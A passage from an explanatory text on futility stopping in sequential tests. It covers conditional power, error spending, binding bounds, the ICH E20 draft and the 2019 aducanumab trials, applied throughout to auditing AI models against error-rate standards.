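Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend the design alternative for the main calculation, even though they call it possibly unrealistic in light of the data, because of its effect on the false failure rate. The proof above limits that rate because F is the true probability of failure for a model with a 5% error rate. If the auditor computes F from the current estimate, F is no longer that probability and the limit no longer holds. For a trial with 90% power that stops when conditional power under the current trend falls below 20%, Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate a false failure rate of 14.7% with two equally spaced looks and 30.6% with six. With the design alternative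 and looks after every tenth of the data up to 70%, the rate is about 10.3%.

Predicting the verdict from the current error rate causes the most wrong stops early in the audit. Suppose the auditor finds 2 errors in the first 20 items. If the observed 10% error rate continues, the model has a 4% chance of earning a certificate, so the auditor stops. But a good model with a 5% error rate makes 2 or more errors in its first 20 items 26% of the time, so this one check would wrongly fail about a quarter of such models. Under the design alternative, the model would still have an 86% chance of passing after the same result.

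Something similar may have happened in LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the cancer drug nintedanib. Like the better-known aducanumab trials of 2019, it ended on a forecast of this kind. In 2011, with 48.5% of the planned events recorded, conditional power under the current trend was 10%, below the trial's threshold of 20%, and the monitoring board recommended that enrolment stop. The final analysis in 2012 found a statistically significant benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues put the interim score at 0.733 and the planned θ at 3.24, and with these values the formula gives a conditional power of 62% under the planned effect. Besides the choice of assumption, another problem was that the interim analysis relied on the investigators' own assessments of disease progression and the final one on a central review. Chance may also have contributed.

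Reverse conditional power measures how often a test that only just succeeds would have had an interim result at least this bad. Calculating it requires no assumption about the true error rate. In the running audit, a model that only just passes finishes with exactly 16 errors. If those errors fall at random among the 239 items, 9 or more land in the first 100 about 17% of the time, and 11 or more do so 2.3% of the time. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping when the probability is 2.5% or below, which here means 11 errors at item 100. With six looks, this rule raises the false failure rate of their trial from 10% to only 11.2%.

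For the running audit, the design alternative or the reverse calculation is a better basis for a stopping rule than predictive power, because the auditor has made a specific promise about models with a 5% error rate. Predictive power is more informative when the auditor wants to give whoever pays for the items an honest forecast. The drawback of the design alternative is that it keeps mediocre models in the audit longer.

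Using a prior to certify a model is riskier than using one to stop a test for futility. With a poor prior, a futility rule keeps some good models from being certified, but it can't certify a bad one. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) examines trials that declare success as soon as the updated probability of a benefit passes 95%. With the paper's example prior and up to 1,000 observations, trials of a useless drug declared success 5% of the time with one look at the data, 13% with five looks and 39% with a look after every observation.

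### Forecasting in both directions

Holmes and Walker use forecasts to certify early as well as to give up. Their method keeps the fixed-size test and tracks two probabilities as the data come in, each calculated under the hypothesis that the auditor would be wrong to abandon.

The first is Q, the probability that the full test would reject the null hypothesis, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true. In the running audit, Q is the chance that a model with a 10% error rate would go on to pass from the current point. If Q is high, even a bad model would probably keep the lead this one has built, and the auditor can certify. The second is Q*, the probability that the full test would not reject, calculated at the design alternative. Q* is F from the proof above, and the auditor stops for futility when it reaches a threshold, 0.99 by default.

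The false certification rate is bounded for the same reason as the false failure rate. For a model at the 10% limit, Q is the true probability of passing, so its expected next value always equals its present value. Q starts at the full test's false certification rate, and the probability that it ever reaches a threshold gamma is at most that rate divided by gamma. Holmes and Walker therefore make the full test slightly stricter, at 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%, and certify when Q reaches 0.95, which keeps the overall false certification rate at or below 5%. The futility rule can't raise this rate, because a model is certified only when Q reaches 0.95.

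In the running audit, two extra items are enough to allow early certification. With 241 items and the same pass mark of 16 errors, a model with a 10% error rate passes 4.6% of the time and one with a 5% error rate passes 90.2% of the time. Certifying whenever Q reaches 0.95 raises the false certification rate to at most 4.8%. A model with 9 errors or fewer at item 200 would then be certified immediately, which would happen about 45% of the time for a model with a 5% error rate.

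Holmes and Walker estimate that early certification saves around 20% of the observations when the null hypothesis is false, but either reduces power by about half a percentage point or requires about 2% more observations. In a simulated test planned for 500 observations, their method had 91% power, against 44% for a test based on an e-process. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it caps the number of observations, which an e-process does not need, but an auditor with a fixed benchmark has such a cap anyway. Holmes and Walker also show that simulation can replace the inequality, which in their example lets the threshold for Q drop from 0.95 to 0.88 without the error rate exceeding 5%.

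None of this helps much with bad models. When the null hypothesis is true, most simulated runs go to the end, so any saving has to come from the futility rule. At the default of 0.99, the rule is so cautious that the running audit would stop at item 100 only with 15 errors, and at a 10% error rate the seventeenth error would arrive about 20 items later anyway. Holmes and Walker suggest choosing a threshold that keeps the limit on false failures small, "say 0.01". That isn't possible for a test with 90% power, since the limit is 0.10 divided by a number no greater than one. An auditor who wants false failures that rare has to plan a larger test.

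### What early stopping saves on real benchmarks

The largest measured savings come from tests of models that answer questions about images. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) replayed the evaluations of 206 such models in batches, using recorded answers from a public leaderboard. They checked the results after each batch with a group sequential design, which uses error spending to divide the total error rate in advance among the planned checks.

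They list six reasons to stop:

- the difference between two models is statistically significant;
- the two models are close enough to count as equal;
- the estimate of a model's score is precise enough;
- the score is clearly above or below a required level;
- a useful improvement has become unlikely, which is futility;
- further items add too little precision to be worth running.

Most of these stops rely on evidence already collected, and only a futility stop predicts the verdict. The savings depend on the reason for stopping. A team that needed a model's score only to within 2.5 points could skip 80% of the examples, while a margin of 1.5 points required about half of them. When the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed 40% of the examples or fewer, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. Those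 close pairs fall in the indifference zone, where stopping early for significance saves few examples and a futility rule could save the most.

One simulation applied the futility rule to a decision about whether to replace a model already in use. The new model had to be at least 2 points better, and the evaluation ended when the data established this with 95% confidence or made it look unlikely. Across 100 random pairs drawn from the top 15 models, the evaluations used 63% of the examples on average. In another simulation, a team picking candidates dropped every model that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. The cut-off eliminated 86 models early and reduced the share of examples used from 50% to 30%.

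The 63% figure combines evaluations that ended in success with those the researchers abandoned, and they do not report how many of each there were. They also do not report how often the rule abandoned a model that was 2 points better, although they had the complete records and could have compared each early verdict with the verdict on the full benchmark. The only relevant setting they state is "a beta of 0.9", which presumably means 90% power, since a beta of 0.9 in the usual sense would fail nine good models in ten. Without the false failure rate, a team can't tell how much of the 37% saving came from abandoning models that should have replaced the old one.

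## Planned looks in drug trials, and binding and non-binding futility bounds

In the running audit, the auditor can count errors after every item, but drug trials rarely allow an analysis after every patient. Patients enrol over months or years, their results arrive late, and someone has to clean the data before each analysis. Trials that allow early stopping therefore usually have a group sequential design, with a few looks at points chosen in advance.

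Companies routinely abandon trials at such looks. On 17 August 2026, AstraZeneca ended a large trial comparing its antibody volrustomig plus chemotherapy with Merck's Keytruda plus chemotherapy in people with lung cancer (Gardner, 2026, *AstraZeneca scraps Phase 3 trial of new bispecific in lung cancer*). The trial's data monitors had concluded at an interim check that volrustomig was unlikely to improve survival.

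### Spending two error rates

Every look uses some of the trial's permitted error, and error spending fixes each look's share before the trial starts. *An Introduction to Group Sequential Methods* (Lewis, 2023) describes a common method, which multiplies the total permitted error by a power of t, the fraction of the planned data collected so far. A higher exponent saves more of the error for the end.

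In *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation using gsDesign*, Anderson and Pedley (2026) work through an example with gsDesign, a free software package. Half the patients get a new treatment and half get a control. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and the planners expect the treatment to improve it by 0.33. The null hypothesis is that the treatment does not help. Alpha is 0.025 and beta is 0.2, so the trial has 80% power. There is one interim look, at half the data.

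The spending functions are

alpha spent by t = 0.025 × t^3.275 and beta spent by t = 0.2 × t^1.5.

At t = 0.5, the look spends 0.0026 of alpha and 0.0707 of beta, leaving 0.0224 and 0.1293 for the final analysis. Anderson and Pedley chose 3.275 to match the O'Brien–Fleming bounds, which are widely used and require very strong results to stop a trial early for success. They chose 1.5 to give the trial a reasonable chance of stopping early if the treatment performs poorly.

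Spending functions also work when a look happens earlier or later than planned. If the monitors meet when 45% of the data are in, they put 0.45 into the same formulas and spend 0.0018 of alpha and 0.0604 of beta. The guarantee holds only if nobody moves the meeting because of the results.

### Solving for the bounds

The trial's test statistic is again the standard score. Call it Z₁ at the look and Z₂ at the end. The planners need four numbers: a futility bound a₁ and a success bound b₁ for the look, a success bound b₂ for the end, and the total number of patients N. The four amounts of error give four equations:

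- If the treatment is worthless, P(Z₁ > b₁) = 0.0026.
- If the treatment is worthless, P(Z₁ < b₁ and Z₂ > b₂) = 0.0224.
- If the treatment works as planned, P(Z₁ < a₁) = 0.0707.
- If the treatment works as planned, P(a₁ < Z₁ < b₁ and Z₂ < b₂) = 0.1293.

The first two equations give the success bounds. A worthless treatment's score has mean zero, and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.80 with probability 0.0026, so b₁ is 2.80. The second equation involves both scores, which have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, because the final score includes the data from the look. Solving it numerically gives b₂ = 1.98, slightly above the 1.96 that a trial with no early look would use.

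The other two equations together determine a₁ and N. If the treatment works as planned, the expected score after n patients is 0.165√n, which is 2.04 at a look after 153 patients. A normal variable falls 1.47 or more below its mean with probability 0.0707, so the futility bound a₁ is 2.04 − 1.47 = 0.57. The last equation holds when N is about 306.

A score of 0.57 means an estimated benefit of about 0.09, or 28% of what the planners hoped for. The trial stops if the result is worse than that.

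### What the look saves and what it costs

A worthless treatment has a 72% chance of scoring below 0.57 at the halfway look, in which case the trial stops. If enrolment pauses during the look, testing a worthless treatment takes about 197 patients on average, including the control group. A trial with no look would always need 290.

If the treatment works as planned, the trial stops for futility 7% of the time, but most of these stopped trials would have failed anyway. By the normal approximation, 306 patients would give about 82% power without a futility bound. The bound lowers this to 80%, so about two of every seven of these stopped trials would have succeeded if they had continued.

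Keeping 80% power takes 306 patients instead of 290, an increase of 5.5%. Most of the increase comes from the futility bound, because an O'Brien–Fleming look for success alone would add about 1%. If the planners added both bounds and kept 290 patients, power would fall to about 78%.

The bound is stricter than the forecasting rules in the previous section. A treatment that scores exactly 0.57 still has a 43% chance of final success if it works as planned, but only 5% if the current trend continues. A rule that stopped trials when conditional power under the planned effect fell to 20% would put the bound near −0.08 and stop only 47% of worthless treatments.

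The design has much less power if the planners overestimated the benefit. Earlier studies in the example suggested a benefit between 0.27 and 0.33. At 0.27, power drops to 63%, and the trial stops for futility about 14% of the time. Anderson and Pedley tried three rules that enlarge the trial when the result at the look is promising but weak. These rules raised power at 0.27 to about 69%. A plain two-look design with a maximum of 366 patients did about as well, and neither approach needed fewer patients on average at every size of benefit. Reaching 80% power at 0.27 took a maximum of 570 patients.

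### The same design as a model audit

Suppose a hospital wants to replace its current model with a new one, and tests each on a separate set of items. The null hypothesis is that the new model is no better. The drug-trial design applies directly, with items taking the place of patients and a certificate taking the place of a successful trial. The auditor drops 72% of useless replacements after half the items, and the planned total number of items is 5.5% larger than for a single final test.

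The running audit tests one model against a fixed standard and has stricter limits on false failure. Its beta is 0.10, so the same function spends 0.035 by the halfway point. The auditor counts whole errors, so no cutoff matches that figure exactly. A model with a 5% error rate makes 11 or more errors in its first 120 items 3.8% of the time, and 12 or more 1.7% of the time.

Stopping at the limit of 12 ends the audit early for 54% of models with a 10% error rate. It raises the false failure rate from 9.3% to 9.7%, which is still within the promised rate. The 239-item plan had just enough slack to absorb this increase.

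With a limit of 11 errors at the look, the auditor abandons 66% of the models at 10%, but the false failure rate rises to 10.6%. Using 251 items and a pass mark of 17 errors lowers the false failure rate to about 9.7%, with a false certification rate of 4.9%. This takes 5% more items, about the same increase as in the drug trial.

An auditor who can count errors continuously gains less from a planned look. Stopping at the seventeenth error already cuts the average audit of a model with a 10% error rate to 169 items. Adding the 12-error limit at item 120 lowers the average to about 154. Planned looks are most useful when results arrive in batches, for example when experts grade the answers once a month.

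### Binding and non-binding bounds

The equations for the success bounds ignored the futility bound. A worthless treatment that scored 0.3 at the look counted as a possible false positive at the end, although the trial should already have stopped. That makes the futility bound non-binding. The total false positive rate is then

0.025 = P(Z₁ > b₁) + P(Z₁ < b₁ and Z₂ > b₂).

Ignoring the futility bound overstates the risk of a false positive if everyone obeys the bound. By the normal approximation, a treatment with no effect has a 0.17% chance of scoring below 0.57 at the look and then finishing above 1.98. Stopping at the look prevents those false positives, so the false positive rate is 2.33%.

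A binding bound takes credit for the difference. Lewis gives the change to the second term:

0.025 = P(Z₁ > b₁) + P(a₁ < Z₁ < b₁ and Z₂ > b₂).

The probability now covers fewer outcomes, so b₂ can be lower. With the same look and interim bounds, b₂ falls from 1.98 to 1.94, so the planners would need roughly 2% fewer patients.

Suppose the trial then scores 0.3 at the look and the company continues anyway, because the drug seems safe and a secondary measure looks good. If companies always ignored the bound, the false positive rate would be 2.7% instead of 2.5%. The increase is small because a treatment that scores so low rarely recovers by chance.

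Ignoring a binding futility bound raises the false positive rate more when the bound is stricter. If the trial had to stop at any score below 1.0, the final success bound could fall to 1.87, and ignoring the stopping rule would then raise the false positive rate to about 3.2%. This futility bound would also stop 15% of trials of treatments that work as planned, so the trial would need even more patients to keep 80% power.

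There is little reason to use a binding bound in the running audit. With 251 items and the limit of 11 errors at item 120, it would shorten the plan by an item or two, but the auditor could not continue after a bad first half without giving up the 5% guarantee.

Mütze, Glimm and colleagues (2018) write in *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* that trials almost always treat futility bounds as non-binding. They still advise setting the bound at the planning stage, because people without a rule may improvise a poor one. Nobody will have calculated how much an improvised rule reduces the trial's power.

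### What regulators ask for

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies write common guidelines, has drafted one on trials that can change course part-way. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) asks companies to specify and justify their futility rules in advance. It generally recommends non-binding rules because deciding whether to stop is "usually not an algorithmic process", since the people deciding may need to weigh safety or other measures of benefit. If a company departs from a binding rule, the draft says, the type I error is no longer controlled and the results may be hard to interpret.

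The draft is more cautious about some other changes, such as enlarging a trial because of its interim result. It notes that this can more than double the type I error rate if the company then analyses the data with the usual methods.

Some commenters found the advice on futility incomplete. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the drug company Teva asks whether binding futility rules are always inadvisable or acceptable under certain conditions. A cancer trials unit in Birmingham asks whether the draft's silence about success bounds means that they are binding. The draft requires companies to set success rules in advance to control the type I error, but does not call them binding.

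EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, pointed out that if the public protocol gives the futility threshold and the trial continues past the look, everyone learns that the interim result beat the threshold. That may change which patients enrol or whether they stay, so EFPIA suggested putting the threshold in a less public document. In an audit, a developer who hears that testing continued past item 120 learns that the model had made fewer than 12 errors by then. This does no harm as long as the developer can't alter the model before the audit ends.

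*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a group of industry statisticians also thought that having to document simulations for a simple futility look might make it harder to include one. EFPIA argued that a trial with no interim look should sometimes need a justification too, because its sponsors may learn only at the end that they should have stopped much earlier. The worked example above supports EFPIA's argument. A trial without a look gives a worthless drug to 145 patients, half of the 290 enrolled, while a two-look design would give it to about 98 on average.

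E20 appears still to be a draft in December 2026. ICH endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), labeled "Not for implementation". The EMA published the European comments in February 2026 and said they would go to the ICH working group. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a notice from the regulator Swissmedic, reports that the guideline ICH's assembly adopted in June 2026 was an annex on good clinical practice. After the November assembly, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported the adoption of a guideline on how long drugs keep. Until ICH adopts a final version, the E20 draft does not replace existing regional guidance.

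### When to look

ICH asks companies to justify the timing of their interim looks as well as their choice of bounds. The worked design shows why a look halfway through the trial is reasonable. The table changes only the timing of the look, keeping the design's maximum of 306 patients and its beta-spending rule. Power changes by a percentage point or two. The last two columns give the average number of patients the futility bound saves when the treatment does not work.

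| Look after | Beta spent | Futility bound | Worthless treatments stopped | Patients saved if enrolment pauses | Patients saved if 75 more enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the data | 0.025 | −0.52 | 30% | about 70 | about 45 |
| 50% of the data | 0.071 | 0.57 | 72% | about 110 | about 55 |
| 75% of the data | 0.130 | 1.37 | 91% | about 70 | about 1 |

At a quarter of the data, the scores of good and worthless treatments still overlap heavily. The spending rule therefore sets a very low bound, which lets most worthless treatments continue. Keeping the bound at 0.57 there would stop 19% of treatments that work as planned. A look at three-quarters of the data identifies nearly all the worthless treatments, but the trial has spent most of its money by then.

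The last column allows for overrun, the patients who join while the monitors wait for and discuss the data. Anderson and Pedley assume 75 of these. Their trial of a worthless treatment then averages 250 patients instead of 197, and the late look saves practically nothing. Auditors also have overrun if they hand out new items before the experts have graded the old ones.

A trial with more power can stop bad treatments while abandoning fewer good ones. Lewis plans a trial with 90% power and a look at 60% of the data, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The look spends only 0.022 of beta, and the futility bound is 0.55. This bound stops 71% of treatments that are worse by exactly the margin the trial allows, almost the same share as in the first example, with less than a third of the beta. The larger sample separates good treatments from bad ones more clearly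 by the look, but the trial needs 832 patients in each group.

These calculations assume that the treatment's benefit is the same early and late in the trial. Immunotherapies for cancer often break this assumption, because patients on the new drug may do no better than the others for several months. Magirr and Jiménez (2021), in *Designing Group Sequential Clinical Trials When a Delayed Effect Is Anticipated*, illustrate this with a redesign of POPLAR, a trial of the lung cancer drug atezolizumab. In their hypothetical run, the survival curves have hardly separated at the first look, after 11 months, and the score is 1.22 in the drug's favour. Five months later it is 2.72, enough to stop for success. A futility bound of 0.57 would have let this trial continue, but one above 1.22 could have ended it.

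Waiting for the effect to appear before taking a first look does not help much either. POPLAR enrolled all its patients within eight months, so the company had already incurred most of the cost by the first look. Magirr and Jiménez conclude that a formal futility rule may have limited value in such trials, where a safety board will stop the trial anyway if the drug is clearly harmful.

An audit of an AI agent can go wrong in a similar way if the auditor counts whichever tasks have finished by the time of the look. Quick tasks finish first, so a good agent that fails mostly on quick tasks may look hopeless halfway through, while a bad agent that fails mostly on long ones may pass the look easily. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the tasks for the first half at random and waiting until all of them have finished.

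## The aducanumab trials, stopped for futility in 2019 and then disputed

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, because a forecast made halfway through gave them little chance of success. Seven months later it announced that one of them had succeeded. The forecast assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and throughout each one. Both assumptions were doubtful because Biogen had raised the dose partway through.

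### Two identical trials and a change of dose

Aducanumab removes clumps of amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and enrolled 1,638 and 1,647 patients with early symptoms at 348 sites in 20 countries. Biogen randomly assigned a third of the patients in each trial to a high dose, a third to a low dose and a third to a placebo. The patients were to have an infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

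The primary outcome was the change in the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes after 78 weeks. A clinician rates the patient from 0 to 3 in six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, and adds up the ratings, so 18 is the worst possible score. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points. It initially planned for 450 patients per group, to have 90% power to detect a drug that reduced this decline by 0.5 points, and later raised the number to 535 because the scores varied more than expected.

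The high dose depended on whether a patient carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's and of the drug's main side effect, swelling in the brain. About two-thirds of the patients carried it. In the high-dose group, carriers were to work up to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight and non-carriers to 10 mg. In July 2016 Biogen began letting patients return to their full dose after the swelling had cleared. In March 2017 it raised the target for carriers in the high-dose group to 10 mg.

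The sites took about 18 months to adopt the second change. ENGAGE had started a month before EMERGE and was about 200 patients ahead by then, so more of its patients began on the old dose. All 14 possible infusions of 10 mg were received by 29% of EMERGE's high-dose patients and 22% of ENGAGE's.

### The forecast that stopped both trials

Biogen planned one futility look, when about half the patients had been in the trials long enough to reach week 78. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for each dose in both trials. Biogen calculated conditional power separately for each trial from that trial's own results, but assumed that the remaining patients would benefit by the average effect seen across the two trials.

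The futility analysis used data up to 26 December 2018 from 803 patients in EMERGE and 945 in ENGAGE. Patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) gives the resulting conditional power for the high dose as 12% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. The independent monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen (2019) announced the decision on 21 March, adding that safety was not the reason.

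The company later repeated the calculation, letting each trial predict only its own future. ENGAGE stayed at 0%, but EMERGE rose to 59%.

The formula for conditional power shows roughly where the difference came from. If the look came exactly halfway, 59% means that EMERGE had a standard score of about 1.5 and was heading for 2.1, above the 1.96 needed for success. Getting 12% from the same starting point requires assuming an effect on the remaining patients so small that, over a whole trial, it would produce a final score of only about 0.1. EMERGE's benefit and ENGAGE's harm had almost cancelled out, so the forecast used an effect close to zero for the remaining patients. Under the planned benefit of 0.5 points, EMERGE's chance of success would have been about 85%.

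The wording of the futility rule was uncertain. The biostatistician Emerson (2022) quotes two versions in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*. In one, the trials are futile if there is less than a 20% chance that both will succeed. In the other, each trial must have less than a 20% chance. Both versions lead to a stop on the pooled forecast. On the separate forecasts, the first version still ends both trials, because ENGAGE had no chance of success, but the second lets both continue. Gallo and Roychoudhury describe the rule as applying to each trial individually, which would have ended ENGAGE and let EMERGE continue on the separate forecasts.

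### Why the two assumptions failed

Pooling the trials was a reasonable idea. Gallo and Roychoudhury consider a trial with 90% power that stops halfway through if its conditional power under the current trend is below 20%. If the drug works as planned, the trial has a 9.2% chance of stopping by mistake. With two such trials and a pooled estimate, each trial's chance falls to 4.6%, because the average of two trials is less noisy than either. By the same formula, pooling also raises the chance of stopping a trial of a worthless drug from 83% to 89%.

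These gains depend on the drug working equally well in both trials. If it works as planned in one and does nothing in the other, the good trial has a 17% chance of reaching the threshold, nearly four times the risk the planners would have calculated. Such a gap seemed unlikely because the protocols were identical, but the March 2017 change gave the two trials different mixtures of doses.

The change also undermined the assumption that the effect was constant over time. To reach week 78 by 26 December 2018, a patient had to start by the end of June 2017, three months after Biogen approved the new dose and long before most sites had finished adopting it. So the look relied almost entirely on patients who had enrolled under the old rules, and Biogen used their results to predict the results of patients who enrolled under the new ones. According to Alzforum's *Exposure, Exposure, Exposure*, a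 report from a December 2019 conference, 18% of patients who enrolled before the change received the full course at 10 mg, against 49% of those who enrolled after it.

Emerson points out that the higher dose would not have mattered if aducanumab did nothing. But Biogen believed that higher doses worked better, which implied that the early results would show less benefit than later ones. The company did not change its futility rule, and Emerson thinks it should have dropped the futility analysis entirely.

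The bound was non-binding, so the monitors and the company could have ignored the result. Gallo and Roychoudhury regard a futility threshold as a flag, and think the two trials differed enough to justify continuing at least to a later look. According to Emerson, by March another 15–20% of the trials' statistical information had come in that the December analysis did not include. Emerson would have examined it before acting.

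### The final results

After the stop, Biogen analysed all the data it had collected up to 20 March 2019, the day before the announcement. This dataset had 65% more observations than the futility analysis had used. The table shows the results for the high dose.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the futility analysis | 803 | 945 |
| Decline compared with placebo at that point | 18% less | 15% more |
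| Conditional power, pooled forecast | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power, separate forecast | 59% | 0% |
| Final decline on placebo, in points | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Final difference from placebo, in points | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

EMERGE's high dose had met its primary endpoint, with 22% less decline than placebo, and had done significantly better on all three secondary measures of thinking and daily life. ENGAGE missed its primary endpoint and all three secondary ones. The low dose did not reach significance in either trial.

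### Approval, and the end of the drug

After Biogen applied for approval in the United States, an outside committee advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2020 on whether EMERGE, considered with the other studies, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain, according to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that the FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, saw no compelling evidence of an effect and called for another study.

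The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, by a faster route that accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid, which the drug had achieved in both trials. It required Biogen to run a confirmatory trial within nine years. Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, report that three members of the advisory committee resigned, several large hospital systems declined to offer the drug, and a congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close work with the company. Biogen halved the price of $56,000 a year, but in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

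Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving up aducanumab and ending its sales. It also stopped ENVISION, the confirmatory trial, and returned the drug's rights to the company Neurimmune, as Higgins, Wasef and Kwakowsky (2026) report in *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*.

### Did the drug work?

Biogen's researchers conclude that the forecasts were inaccurate and that the company should not have stopped the trials. Staff and patients did not know who was on the drug when they gathered the data, and the statisticians followed the analysis plan written in advance. The researchers consider it very unlikely that chance would produce a benefit on four measures at once. In June 2019 the FDA also thought it would have been better not to declare futility.

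Biogen attributed ENGAGE's failure to its lower doses and a few patients who declined very fast. Nine people in its high-dose group worsened by more than 8 points, and eight of them were among the first 800 to enrol. In Biogen's analysis of only the patients who joined after the dose change, the high dose reduced decline by 0.53 points in EMERGE and 0.48 in ENGAGE.

The critics think chance explains the results at least as well. Knopman, Jones and Greicius (2020), in *Failure to demonstrate efficacy of aducanumab*, hold that trials with divergent outcomes cannot prove that the drug works, and they support a third trial. Knopman had been an investigator at one of the trial sites. Hoffman (2020), in *Aducanumab*, quotes their main point, which is that EMERGE's placebo group declined more than ENGAGE's. That would make the drug look better in EMERGE even if it had no effect. The placebo groups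 differed by 0.18 points, nearly half of the claimed benefit, and groups of this size often differ that much by chance.

Lon Schneider, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Southern California, used Biogen's published figures to calculate results the company had left out, for patients who joined before the dose change. In a comment published by Alzforum, he put the high-dose group 0.25 points ahead of placebo in EMERGE and 0.43 points behind it in ENGAGE. A smaller dose can explain a smaller benefit, but it less easily explains why patients would do worse than on placebo. Alzforum also reports that among patients who joined after the change, the low-dose group did nearly as well as the high-dose group.

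A simple average of the two final results gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.10. The trials differ by 0.42 points, a gap that would occur about one time in twenty if the drug worked equally well in both. These figures are consistent with a small real effect, or with no effect and some luck in EMERGE. Evidence from similar drugs is also mixed. Heidebrink and Paulson note that lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, met all its goals in a large trial with a benefit of 0.45 points, while gantenerumab failed despite removing a similar amount of amyloid.

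Biogen's claim that the futility forecast was wrong about EMERGE is compatible with the critics' claim that nobody has shown that the drug works. In the editorial *Aducanumab Trials EMERGE but Don't ENGAGE*, Schneider (2022) uses Biogen's own explanation to argue that if two identical trials have truly different effects, neither confirms the other, and the company should have started a third in the spring of 2019.

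### How the stop damaged the evidence

Schneider also argues that every analysis after a futility stop is post hoc, meaning that the analysts chose it after seeing results, and that EMERGE therefore needed a much stricter threshold than 0.05. Biogen answers that it never tested for success at the interim look and so had used none of its permitted error. Biogen has the stronger argument in one respect, because repeated looks raise the false positive rate by giving a trial that fails at one look another chance to succeed at the next, and Biogen had stopped its trials for good.

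The stricter threshold also depends on how much of the planned data one thinks the trials had. In a four-look plan that Emerson uses as an illustration, with O'Brien–Fleming success bounds, a trial needs a score of 2.81 after half the data and 2.30 after three-quarters. EMERGE's final score was about 2.5. That would be a failure if the trials stopped about halfway, as Schneider describes, but a success if they had about 75% of their planned information, as Emerson estimates.

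Emerson raises the more serious problem that Biogen had two trials and built its case on the better one. That gives an ineffective drug two chances to appear to work, so Emerson puts EMERGE's real type I error at 0.02 or more. The company could also have promoted the low dose if it had come out ahead. Schneider cites the FDA's statistical review, which gives an error rate of up to 9.75% if a company may choose freely between the doses. Finishing both trials would have made the results more precise, but Biogen could still have picked the better one.

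The stop also kept Biogen from testing its explanation on the patients with the best access to the full dose. These were the roughly 1,200 people across the two trials who joined after about 20 September 2017, too late to reach week 78 before the announcement. Biogen has partial results for them, but these are not enough to establish whether a full course of 10 mg slows the disease over 78 weeks.

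Restarting the trials could not recover the evidence lost by stopping them, because patients had been off the drug for varying numbers of months and knew how the trials had turned out. In January 2020 the FDA allowed Biogen to offer them aducanumab again in a new study with a target of 2,400 patients, but that study had no placebo group. Only a new controlled trial could settle the matter, and Biogen ended that trial, ENVISION, before it could do so.

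### What stopping saved, and for whom

Heidebrink and Paulson point out that stopping a trial for futility at the midpoint saves much less than half the cost, because much of the money is spent early, on setting up sites and finding patients. Recruitment for EMERGE and ENGAGE had ended in July 2018, eight months before the stop, so Biogen saved mainly on infusions, scans and visits. Similarly, if experts have already written and answered all the items for a model audit, stopping halfway saves only the cost of running the model on the remaining items.

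Some participants learned of the stop from the national news before their clinic called them. Heidebrink and Paulson write that such abrupt endings can be devastating, particularly for people who did not know that a trial could end early. After this and other sudden stops in 2018 and 2019, a working group called Participant FIRST drew up 17 recommendations. They include explaining when people sign up that a trial may end early, telling them quickly by email and phone if it does, and holding a personal closing meeting.

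Continuing the trials would also have put patients at risk. About 35% of those on the high dose developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms but occasionally with seizures. Gallo and Roychoudhury reject the view, which gained ground after aducanumab, that researchers should generally avoid futility analyses. They ask how a company could keep patients on a drug once it is clear from the data that it does not work. In this case, they object to the threshold and how it was applied. Emerson would have stopped at the halfway point only if conditional power on the current trend was below 1.5% in both trials, whereas Biogen's threshold was 20%.

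### Auditing a model that changes

An auditor could repeat Biogen's pooling mistake when auditing a model that two hospitals want to use. Suppose each hospital has its own 239-item audit, which the auditor stops if the model's estimated chance of passing falls below 20%. After 100 items, the model has made 6 errors at the first hospital and 16 at the second. If its error rate at the first hospital stays at 6%, it has a 79% chance of passing there. Using the pooled rate of 11%, the auditor would estimate that chance at 9% and stop an audit that was going well. The auditor should check whether the two hospitals' results are compatible before pooling them, and 6 errors against 16 is a good reason to doubt that they are.

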